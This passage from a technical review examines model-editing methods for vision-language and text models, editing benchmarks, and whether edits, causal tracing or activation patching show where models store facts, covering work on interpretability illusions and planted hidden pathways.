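*Nullu* writes states as rows, so the edited matrix $W'$ maps a state $x$ to $xW'$. The edit removes the chosen directions from $x$ before the original matrix is applied. With a single direction, this is the rank-one edit, written for rows instead of columns, with that direction as the key and zero as the new value.

Akl, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *HIME*, object that treating all edited layers alike can also delete real objects. In their example, Nullu removed an invented chair from a description but also the bed that was in the picture. HIME therefore scales the edit at each layer $\ell$ by a number $s_\ell$ between 0 and 1:

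$$W'_\ell = (I - s_\ell VV^\top)\,W_\ell$$

To set $s_\ell$, the researchers compare the layer's attention weights on accurate and false descriptions. If the two distributions are similar, they assume the layer is poor at telling the descriptions apart and edit it more strongly.

Both studies used CHAIR, a benchmark that checks the objects mentioned in a description against the photograph's labels. The table shows the share of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the picture.

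| Model | Unedited | Nullu | HIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% | 21.4% | 16.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

Nullu's result depends on how many directions it removes. On LLaVA-1.5, removing four gave a CHAIR score of 15.2% (lower is better), while removing two gave 20.2% and removing eight gave 17.8%. Yang and colleagues compared these settings on CHAIR itself, which biases the best score in Nullu's favour. HIME was just as sensitive, with 13.8% for five directions and 20.2% for two.

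The abstract of *HIME* reports an average reduction in hallucination of 61.8%, but the scores in the table work out to about 38%. Some of that reduction may come from beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences while the model writes. Akl and colleagues used it for LLaVA-1.5, where beam search alone lowers the hallucination rate from 20.4% to 19.5%. The reason for scaling by layer is also unclear, because the paper describes the middle layers as the most robust to hallucination in one place and as more susceptible in another. HIME did lower the rate for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 8.4% to 6.0%.

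### How researchers score an edit

Researchers use four measures to test whether an edit to one fact worked as intended, since lower hallucination rates do not show this. The examples here are for a model that has just learned to recognise a nadaswaram, a wooden wind instrument.

| Measure | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question and picture | "What is this instrument called?" |
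| Generality | A reworded question, or another picture of the same thing | The same question about a different nadaswaram |
| Locality | Unrelated questions, with or without a picture | A question about a photograph of a street |
| Portability | Other questions that draw on the new knowledge | "In which region is this wind instrument commonly played at weddings?" |

Let $f$ be the model before the edit, $f'$ the model after it, and $a$ the new answer. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, define reliability and locality as

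$$\text{Reliability} = \Pr\big[f'(x_{\text{edited}}) = a\big] \qquad \text{Locality} = \Pr\big[f'(x_{\text{unrelated}}) = f(x_{\text{unrelated}})\big]$$

Generality is measured the same way as reliability, but on reworded questions or new pictures. Locality compares the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit, not with the correct answers, so a mistake that the edit leaves unchanged counts as a success.

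### Repeating the new answer against the picture

Most locality tests use randomly chosen questions, whose keys probably overlap little with the edited one. Han and colleagues tested cases closer to the edit and found a failure they call transient blindness. In their example, an edit teaches the model that a boy in a photograph is wearing black shoes. When asked about the shoes' colour, the edited model then answers "black" even if it is shown a boy in yellow shoes or given no picture.

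MEND, in which a second network predicts the weight change, and SERAC, which stores edits in a separate memory, scored 0.99 on most of the usual measures. New tests combined the edited question and picture with similar and unrelated ones, and counted how often the model avoided the new answer. Most methods scored below 0.5 on these tests. SERAC and two others scored below 0.3 without a picture, below 0.2 with similar questions or pictures, and below 0.1 with mismatched ones.

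We would expect this from the rank-one formula if keys depend mainly on the question. Han and colleagues also traced which tokens contributed to the answer, and found that the visual tokens' share in the upper layers dropped after a MEND edit. They then trained MEND with an extra penalty for changing the model's output on mismatched, similar and missing pictures. This raised the scores to about 0.7 without a picture and with similar inputs, and to 0.6 with mismatched ones.

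However, one of the tests can be too strict. It asks a similar question about the edited picture and counts the new answer as an error. If the edited question was about the boy's shoes and the similar one asks what colour they are, the new answer, "black", is correct but is marked wrong. Han and colleagues' own method did poorly on this test, perhaps partly because of the scoring. The tests with no picture or an unrelated one don't have this problem, but they can be too lenient, since any answer other than the new one passes, even nonsense.

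### Learning a name without the knowledge behind it

An edit can also have too little effect. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 3,216 pictures of 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other things specific to a culture. They first tested how well models could describe these things from their names and name them from pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B described 67.7% correctly but scored only 34.9% on naming. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 77.4% and 36.3%, so the larger size improved description much more than naming.

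The researchers then corrected 864 of Qwen3-VL-8B's recognition errors, one at a time. The table shows six of the eight methods they compared, with all scores in percent.

| Method | Edited picture | Another picture of the same thing | Unrelated pictures (locality) | Portability: appearance, text only | Portability: facts, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the adapter | 98.7 | 22.6 | 78.2 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
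| Fine-tuning the last backbone layer | 100.0 | 70.3 | 84.4 | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 85.9 | 80.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| WISE-T, which chooses between old and edited weights | 100.0 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 17.3 | 14.2 |
| GRACE, which reuses stored states for near-identical inputs | 100.0 | 6.4 | 99.2 | 21.3 | 17.0 |
| IKE, which adds examples to the prompt | 96.8 | 96.4 | 29.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |

Every method corrected the model's output for the edited picture, but those whose corrections carried over to new pictures also tended to change outputs for unrelated ones. GRACE changed almost no other outputs but failed on a second picture of the same instrument. IKE, which changes no weights, carried its corrections over to new pictures but also changed outputs for unrelated ones.

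Portability was low, between 7% and 28% across three models. IKE scored highest, and no other method exceeded 22%. Fine-tuning the adapter cannot affect the answer to a question without a picture, so the 21.3% reported for this method must be the unedited model's score. None of the other methods beat that score on those questions, which means learning to recognise a nadaswaram did not help the model describe one.

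Nikandrou and colleagues also compared answers to portability questions before and after editing. Between 77% and 88% stayed the same, and the rest improved about as often as they got worse. They conclude that the low scores mostly reflect gaps that existed before the edit. Some of these gaps are missing facts, which no edit to recognition could supply. Even in text alone, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 39.3% on factual questions across the benchmark.

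But correct recognition should have let the model recall the facts it knew. The researchers suggest that models may recall facts in earlier layers than the ones most of these methods edit, so the name becomes available too late. Fine-tuning the adapter, which comes before all those layers, beat fine-tuning the last layer on facts by only 2 to 5 points.

Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers applied 50 edits in a row. The rank-one formula shows how a later edit can undo an earlier one. If the first edit maps $k_1$ to $v_1$ and a second edit maps $k_2$ to $v_2$, the first key now gives

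$$W''k_1 = v_1 + \frac{k_2^\top k_1}{k_2^\top k_2}\,(v_2 - W'k_2)$$

In the example, suppose a second edit maps (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0). The first key, (1, 0), then gives (0.8, −0.12) instead of the (0, 1) produced by the first edit. Real editing methods are more complicated, but fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. After a long series of edits to the last layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model got 54.4% of the most recent quarter of the edits right and 19.2% of the earliest quarter. WISE-T got 24.8% of the most recent quarter right and 29.6% of the earliest, so its problem was probably interference among the stored edits rather than forgetting.

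### Deciding when an edit applies

Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, attribute these failures to two causes. An edit may change the layers that produce the answer but not those that hold the underlying association, so it fails to carry over to related questions. The edited fact may also have nearly the same internal representation as unrelated facts, so the edit changes them too.

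The usual tests can miss both problems. VisEdit, an earlier method, scored 95% for generality and 100% for locality on the model BLIP2-OPT, but only 54% and 48% on finer-grained versions of the same tests.

The method, LDKE, addresses each cause separately. To choose layers, it decodes the hidden state at the last position just before and after each MLP, as the logit lens does, and measures how much that MLP raises the log-probability of the new answer. It considers only the second half of the backbone and edits the layers with the largest increases. This takes a single run, whereas patching every layer would be more direct but far slower.

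The other part is a classifier that compares each incoming question with the edited one. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, the model uses the edited weights, and otherwise it uses the original ones. Gu and colleagues train the classifier to place logically related questions close to the edit and similar-looking but unrelated ones far away. Overlap between raw keys does not separate the two kinds of question in this way. They report that LDKE is better than earlier methods at applying edits to related questions and leaving answers to unrelated ones unchanged. But the model needs two sets of weights, and every edit depends on the classifier matching questions correctly.

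LDKE edits only the second half of the backbone, while MultEdit edits an early layer, and both studies cite causal experiments to support their choice. A successful edit may therefore reveal little about where a fact is stored.

### Reading the weights themselves

All these methods change a matrix without a full account of what else it does, so researchers have to discover the side effects by testing. Predicting them would require knowing what each part of the matrix contributes. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to provide this by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

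$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece responds to the direction $v_c$ in the input and writes the direction $u_c$ to the output. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small, and including it makes the sum exact. A rank-one edit adds one more such piece. Because the pieces are parts of the model's own weights, changing one changes the model directly. Transcoders instead use a separate network to imitate an MLP.

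A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The researchers, who work with the company Goodfire, look for a split in which the model needs only a few simple pieces for any given input. At each position, a second network estimates the importance of each piece on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be weakened by any amount, or removed, without changing the output.

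Removing any combination of unimportant pieces must leave the output unchanged, which is a stricter requirement than being able to remove them all at once. Two pieces whose effects cancel, like the components that a circuit analysis can miss, could be removed together without changing the output. Removing only one would change it, so both count as important. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and ones chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible.

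They applied the method to a text model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces were easy to interpret, including some in the attention layers that spanned several heads. As a proof of concept, they used the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about a hundred times as many parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether weights that also process visual tokens would split as cleanly.

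## Does a successful edit show where something is stored?

Although MultEdit and LDKE succeed in different layers, researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence of localisation. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. An edit at a certain place changes a behaviour as intended.
2. The edit would not do so unless the behaviour were stored there.
3. So the behaviour is stored there.

An editing experiment supports only step 1. Step 2 is an assumption, and the rank-one edit already gives a reason to doubt it. The formula makes a matrix return the value $v$ for the key $k$ whatever the matrix contained before. If $W$ consists entirely of zeros, and so stores nothing at all, the edited matrix is

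$$W' = \frac{v\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

and $W'k$ still equals $v$. If the model then gives the new answer, we learn that its later layers turn $v$ into that answer. We learn nothing about what the matrix held before the edit.

An edit can also leave the old fact in the model. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes "superficial editing", in which a text model gives the new answer to the edited prompt but returns to the old one when the prompt changes. In one example, an edit made the model name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. When the same prompt followed a question that mentioned Biden, the model answered "Joe Biden" again. The researchers traced this partly to attention heads in later layers, which still held the original fact. In related work on deleting knowledge, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) question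 whether confining a change to selected parameters is a sign that the knowledge has gone.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between location and editing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter text model. They used 652 facts that the model knew, such as which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in. They located each fact with causal tracing, the form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's name and then restores internal states, in this case the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME, a rank-one editing method from 2022, to replace the right answer with a false one such as "Sweden", and repeated the edit at each of nine layers.

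ROME's inventors chose to edit an early-to-middle layer because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, were largest near it. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. If an edit works because it reaches the stored fact, an edit at layer 17 should work better for facts that trace to layer 17 than for facts that trace to layer 5.

Facts with larger tracing effects were not easier to edit. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits to these facts were slightly less successful (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

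These two percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, where success varied more. Across four methods in all and five editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It did best on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name.

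Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where a model's states carry information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights best alters the output. They suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. They did not conclude that tracing is worthless, and they limited their claims to short English prompts and two fairly small models.

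Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two text models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA. It was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effects had already declined. Both figures compare layers, not individual facts, so even the LLaDA result does not contradict the finding on GPT-J.

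There is also some evidence from a vision-language model, Gemma 3, on which Gu and colleagues tested LDKE with three ways of choosing layers. The edited model gave the new answer to the edited question 94.8% of the time when they used the last three layers, 95.2% when they used causal tracing, and 96.0% when they used their own method. On the finer-grained test of generality, causal tracing scored 75.0% and the last three layers 70.9%. The choice of layers therefore made some difference to how well an edit carried over, but almost none to whether it worked on the edited question, which is the result that usually serves as evidence of location.

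### Truthfulness in sixteen heads

Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, so their finding might not apply to a small, carefully chosen set of components. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested such a case in Alpaca-7B, a text model with 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). The behaviour was truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

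They followed an earlier study that had claimed success with this method. For every head, they trained a linear probe to tell from the head's output whether the model had just read a truthful or an untruthful answer, and they kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each chosen head's output $o_h$ while the model wrote its answers:

$$\tilde o_h = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

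Here $u_h$ is the direction from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average on truthful ones, $\sigma_h$ is how much its output normally varies along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The score was truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model could not score well by declining to answer.

As a control, they applied the same edit to 16 different sets of 16 randomly chosen heads. Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect, while editing the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this is strong evidence that truthfulness is stored in those 16 heads.

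Wang and Veitch then replaced the calculated shift with a trained one. They used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train an edit that made the truthful answer more likely relative to the other. In each layer, the edit changes the residual stream from $r$ to

$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen heads in that layer, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream, and $o$ is the combined output of the layer's heads. Training adjusts $b_h$, which determines what the edit writes, and $a$, which determines how strongly it acts on a given input.

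Training the edit on the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked about as well as training it on all the heads at once. But so did training it on many of the same random sets that had failed under the calculated shift, so the clear advantage the chosen heads seemed to have came from the kind of edit.

Editing sixteen heads might allow too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test with one head at a time. Of 24 heads picked at random, five matched the result of training on all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would do equally well, though with only 24 tested the number could be roughly 70 to 430. If success at one head proved that truthfulness is stored there, it would have to be stored separately in each of these heads.

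The single-head edits were not fully confined to single heads. The restriction applies to $b_h$, which has 128 numbers per head, but as the formula is written, $a$ has 4,096 numbers and reads the output of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit that writes through one head can therefore use information from the others. Restricting $a$ in the same way would show how much the results for the five heads depend on this information. The original claim would still fail, because edits through the heads chosen by the probes could also use this information and still did no better than edits through random heads.

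Editing the chosen heads worked slightly better than editing random heads only on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, but they do not regard this result as firm evidence.

### Why each place needs its best edit

Step 2 of the argument is that the edit would have failed elsewhere. When an edit fails elsewhere, the cause may be either the location or the edit itself. Suppose the best possible edit at either head A or head B would raise a score to 80. At A, the difference between the two averages happens to point almost exactly the right way, and the calculated shift raises the score to 70. At B, the difference is mostly noise, and the shift raises the score only to 40. Since either head could reach 80, the 30-point gap reflects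 how well the method of calculating the shift suits each head.

The study of truthfulness had this problem. Its probes and its shift were both computed from the same recorded outputs, so the heads with the most accurate probes were also the heads where the shift was best estimated. Testing more random sets of heads would not have helped, because the method put every one of them at a disadvantage. Only comparing the best edit at each place removes that disadvantage, so that any remaining gap is due to the place.

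In practice, researchers can only approximate the best edit by training one. The 19 single heads that fell short may be worse places to edit, or training may have failed to find a good edit there. The test is therefore better at refuting a claim about where something is stored than at confirming it. If trained edits succeed at many places, the proposed place is not special. Success at only one place is some evidence for the claim, but a better training method might find edits that work elsewhere.

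*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) compares edits at different places in the model by adjusting their strength until all have the same effect on the intended output, then measuring how much each changes predictions that should have stayed the same. This could distinguish places that look equal when only the edit's success is measured.

### Three meanings of "stored in"

Much of the confusion arises because "the model stores this fact in layer 4" can mean at least three things, each with its own test.

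| Meaning | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable from | A probe or lens recovers the information from the states there | Whether the model uses it |
| Needed at | The behaviour fails when researchers remove what that place contributes | Whether the place holds the information or only passes it on |
| Changeable at | An edit there changes the behaviour as intended | Whether an edit elsewhere would do as well |

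Probing and editing can give different results at the same place in a model. De Senneville and colleagues could read object names along a trained probe's directions but could hardly change them by editing along those directions. In Alpaca-7B, however, an edit at the five single heads made the model more truthful, although probes read truthfulness from those heads poorly.

Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. To correct an answer, it is enough to find one place where the answer can be changed, even if 200 others would work too. But Wang and Veitch argue that monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require those heads to be unique or at least necessary, because otherwise the behaviour could change through heads that nobody is watching.

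### Copied states, controls and usefulness

These results count against inferring a location from a trained edit. They count less against activation patching, because the model computed the copied state itself. A trained edit fits thousands of numbers to produce the desired output, while in patching the researcher chooses only where to copy from and where to copy to. In the letter task with Qwen3-VL-8B, nobody trained the relay heads' values to produce the predicted letter, which was different from the answer in the run they came from. A copied state can still mislead by activating a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use.

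Random controls are also more informative with copied states, because the researcher can copy any heads from the same source run without fitting a recipe to each one. In the letter task, copying random heads almost never produced the predicted answer. In their study of spatial relations, Stöhr and colleagues steered the few heads that patching had picked out in each model, then the same number of random heads. Only steering the selected heads reliably improved accuracy. This is useful evidence, but they applied one steering recipe to both sets, as in the first experiment on truthfulness, so the result does not show how much the best edit to the random heads could improve accuracy.

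Fixing predictions in advance also stops researchers from deciding afterwards what counts as success. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether it is worth training only the layers that causal tests had identified as responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. For each model, the researchers trained only those layers in one version and all layers in another, using the same corrections. In the Qwen model, the localised version had 3.3 million trainable parameters and the other had 15 million. Before any run, the researchers set six criteria, one of which required the localised version to match or beat the other with at most a third of the trainable parameters. Results were mixed across five model families.

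An edit can be useful wherever the behaviour is stored. A developer who needs LLaVA to name a building correctly can judge an edit by its effects on that question and on others, without having to work out where the name is stored.

### MultEdit and the early layers

Basu and colleagues present MultEdit as validation of their finding that LLaVA retrieves facts from early MLP layers. Their experiment includes a comparison between layers, a control that many others lack. It also comes fairly close to an optimal-edit test, because the method searches for the best new value at whichever layer it edits. Edits to layer 2 worked best. In an appendix, however, they report that edits to middle and late layers also had "non-trivial" success, and they cite Hase and colleagues for the same pattern in text models.

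The advantage of early layers can be explained without assuming that they store the fact. MultEdit always edits at the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". According to the same study, attention in layers 16 and 17 contributes most to moving information from those words to the last position. An edit at "this building" in layer 25 comes too late for that transfer, even if layer 25 holds the fact. A fairer comparison would also choose the best position for each layer, which for late layers is probably the last token.

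Basu and colleagues also compared tracing and editing only on average, rather than question by question as Hase and colleagues did, and they did not edit randomly chosen components as a control. Some of their edits inserted facts about rare landmarks that LLaVA had probably never learned, so these edits could not show where LLaVA stores a fact, only where someone can add one.

### Gaze heads and their controls

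*Gaze Heads* has more controls. The researchers tested random heads and all heads together on new strips, and they also tried sets of heads chosen by two rival methods. When they varied the strength of the intervention, a much weaker version still redirected 79.8% of answers, compared with 13.8% for random heads.

The rival sets are a problem for any claim that this function resides in the 100 gaze heads alone. Editing the gaze heads redirected 83.1% of answers, but editing the two rival sets, which were made up mostly of other heads, still redirected 69.0% and 60.2%. The first shared 43 heads with the gaze heads, and the second shared 26.

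In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested the random control more thoroughly on the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 12 variants of the method for finding such heads, including the gaze-head recipe, and took the top 100 heads from each. The model saw four photographs in a two-by-two grid and had to choose a letter. They forced the heads' attention onto the photograph with the right answer, then onto a wrong one, and measured how much the right letter's probability differed between the two cases. For each set of heads, they did the same with 20 random sets from the same layers.

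None of the 12 selected sets of heads clearly beat its random sets. With comics as the source, the gaze-head recipe produced a difference of −0.003, compared with an average of −0.039 for random heads. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so one random draw is a poor control on this task. These results show that the advantage of gaze heads depends on the task. They do not overturn the result on comic strips, where the model wrote free text and random sets of several sizes all scored between about 7% and 16%. Kadir and Sonntag also used the strongest setting, and a small trial at weaker settings suggested that several of the selected sets differ from random ones.

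Blocking the heads' view of the image gave a different ranking. It had no measurable effect for the gaze-head recipe, which fits the earlier finding that the model could usually do the letter task without the gaze heads. The effect was largest for heads selected by how much the words of a request such as "Find the truck" attended to the object. Blocking those lowered the right answer's probability by about 0.12, while blocking random heads did almost nothing. Although the model needs these heads for the answer, they steered it no better than random heads when photographs were the source (0.148 against 0.147).

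As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an optimal-edit test on a vision-language model. For gaze heads, the test would involve training separate changes in attention for the 100 selected heads and for many random sets of heads from the same layers, then comparing how well these edits work on new strips. The current intervention shifts attention by the same fixed amount in every head, which may work for heads that already follow the description but disrupt others. If trained edits to random heads redirected as many answers as trained edits to the gaze heads, successful redirection would no longer be evidence that the selected heads are special.

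## Does an intervention reveal the model's normal working?

Researchers transplant a state or force a head's attention to learn about the ordinary model, but they measure an altered one. Their conclusions assume that the rest of the model still computes as it does in an ordinary run. If copying one vector changes the answer from "cat" to "dog", they infer that later layers normally read the animal's identity from that position. This inference fails if the copied vector caused a computation in those layers that no photograph causes. Comparing the best edit at each position doesn't test whether the computation is normal, because all of those edits might work through abnormal computation.

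### States the model never enters

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intervention can easily take a model outside its normal range. Suppose the states for pictures of cats fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes contains pairs that can be combined to give a point outside it. A researcher who patches single coordinates between enough pairs of cat pictures will therefore create states that no cat picture produces.

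They also tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains one or more directions so that copying a state's component along them produces a chosen answer. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other. Copying a whole state avoids this problem at the patched position, since the model computed that state itself. But a cat's state surrounded by a dog's visual tokens may still be a combination that never normally occurs.

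An abnormal state is harmless if the next matrix $W$ maps its unusual part $v$ to zero, because then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the later layers are unaffected. It is harmful if it activates something that is inactive in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues built a small network that chooses class A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate only the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. When they added the average difference between the classes to two inputs of class B, the network put both in class A. The first unit was active for one input, as usual, but only the third was active for the other. Someone checking only the answers would count both cases as evidence of the normal mechanism. The same abnormal state can also appear harmless in one context and cause a wrong answer in another.

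Penalizing unusual states during training made the states that DAS produced in a 7-billion-parameter model more natural without lowering accuracy. But Grant and colleagues warn that smaller deviations don't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they had no general way to tell harmful deviations from harmless ones.

### Detectors tested on known cases

Testing a detector of harmful deviations requires interventions known to work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four text models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Each pathway consisted of 24 artificial units that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models'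 ordinary answers did not change. An intervention could still activate the units by pushing an internal state past its usual range. If switching off the units made a successful intervention fail, the intervention had worked through the planted pathway.

The table shows how well three detectors picked out these successes. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a success through the planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers the averages for different models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

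| Detector | Pathway pushes single neurons outside their usual range | Only the combination of neurons is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the altered state from natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limit later neurons to their usual range and see how much of the answer's lead is lost | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later states closer to natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

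Distance often did worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. Examining later layers worked much better, except when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of activations was abnormal.

Training also made the problem worse. When DAS could use the more visible kind of planted pathway, those pathways supplied over half of the answer's lead in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task. This percentage was usually lower on the "is" or "are" task, where the models' own signal is stronger.

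In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the strongest natural directions. About 30% of that version's successes on "is" or "are" in Qwen2.5-7B showed signs of a hidden pathway. The low figure for standard methods is only partly reassuring, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

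### Waking a silent pathway

A patch can activate a silent pathway even in a network that only adds and multiplies. For example, a network might have three internal numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. For an input $x$, both $a$ and $c$ equal $x$, while $b$ is always 0. Nothing in the network uses $a$, and the output is $b + c$, so it equals $x$ and comes entirely through $c$.

Now patch the direction $a+b$ from a run with input 2 into a run with input 0. The internal states are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), and the direction, scaled to length one, is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The first state measures $2/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2$ along it and the second measures 0, so the patched state is

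$$(0,0,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (1,1,0)$$

The patch sets $b$ to 1, which moves the output from 0 to 1. Copying $a$ or $b$ alone would change nothing, because $b$ is 0 in both runs and nothing downstream uses $a$. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in $a$ to set $b$ to a value it never normally has.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, introduced this problem with a version of the network that counts $b$ twice. In that version, the patch moves the output all the way to 2, as copying $c$ would. They call a direction like $a$ disconnected and one like $b$ dormant.

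MLPs have many disconnected directions because their second matrix turns a long vector into a short one. In GPT-2 small, an older text model, it turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues tested this model on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping, then John hands milk to someone, so the right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared once. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, that later heads use this signal to pick the other name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

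They used DAS to find one direction for this signal inside that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows the percentage of the right name's logit lead that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Copied from the other run | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
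| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is only the part that the three main heads that pick the name do not read. The direction found there kept nearly all its effect without this part. The direction found in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the MLP's whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the method found a direction with a stronger effect, so such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

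The same arithmetic helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers where tracing did not find it. Makelov and colleagues showed that a rank-one weight edit often has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions in a larger GPT-2, the edits almost stopped working. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by acting through a dormant pathway.

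### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test can also reject a genuine direction. In the network that counts $b$ twice, the direction $c$ carries the input, but they calculate that removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect.

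That figure depends on a detail of the calculation. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it at the shorter length. If it is scaled back to length one, as in an ordinary patch, it has the full effect, but so does what remains of $a+b$. The network has a single output number, so only one direction is left after everything disconnected is removed, and with this rescaling the test cannot tell a genuine direction from a false one. The example is too small to show how well the test works in GPT-2.

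A more basic objection is that two descriptions of the network are equally accurate. In the version with output $b+c$, patching $a+b$ moves the output by 1, and patching $a-b$ moves it by −1. We can say either that $a$ and $b$ play no part in the output, or that $a+b$ and $a-b$ both carry the input and always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept both descriptions as possible but find the second implausible for real models, because it would require near-perfect cancellation in many MLPs. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as part of the network's geometry, which interpretability methods should be able to find.

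They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. A researcher who counted changed answers would probably not have been misled. But the smaller effect on the logits still needs an explanation, and the whole MLP's effect of −8% suggests that the direction does not describe what the MLP normally contributes.

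*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns the comparison with the whole state into a general check. For small changes, the effects of copying each perpendicular part of a state separately add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. In the example, the parts $a+b$, $a-b$ and $c$ contribute 1, −1 and 2, which add up to 2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

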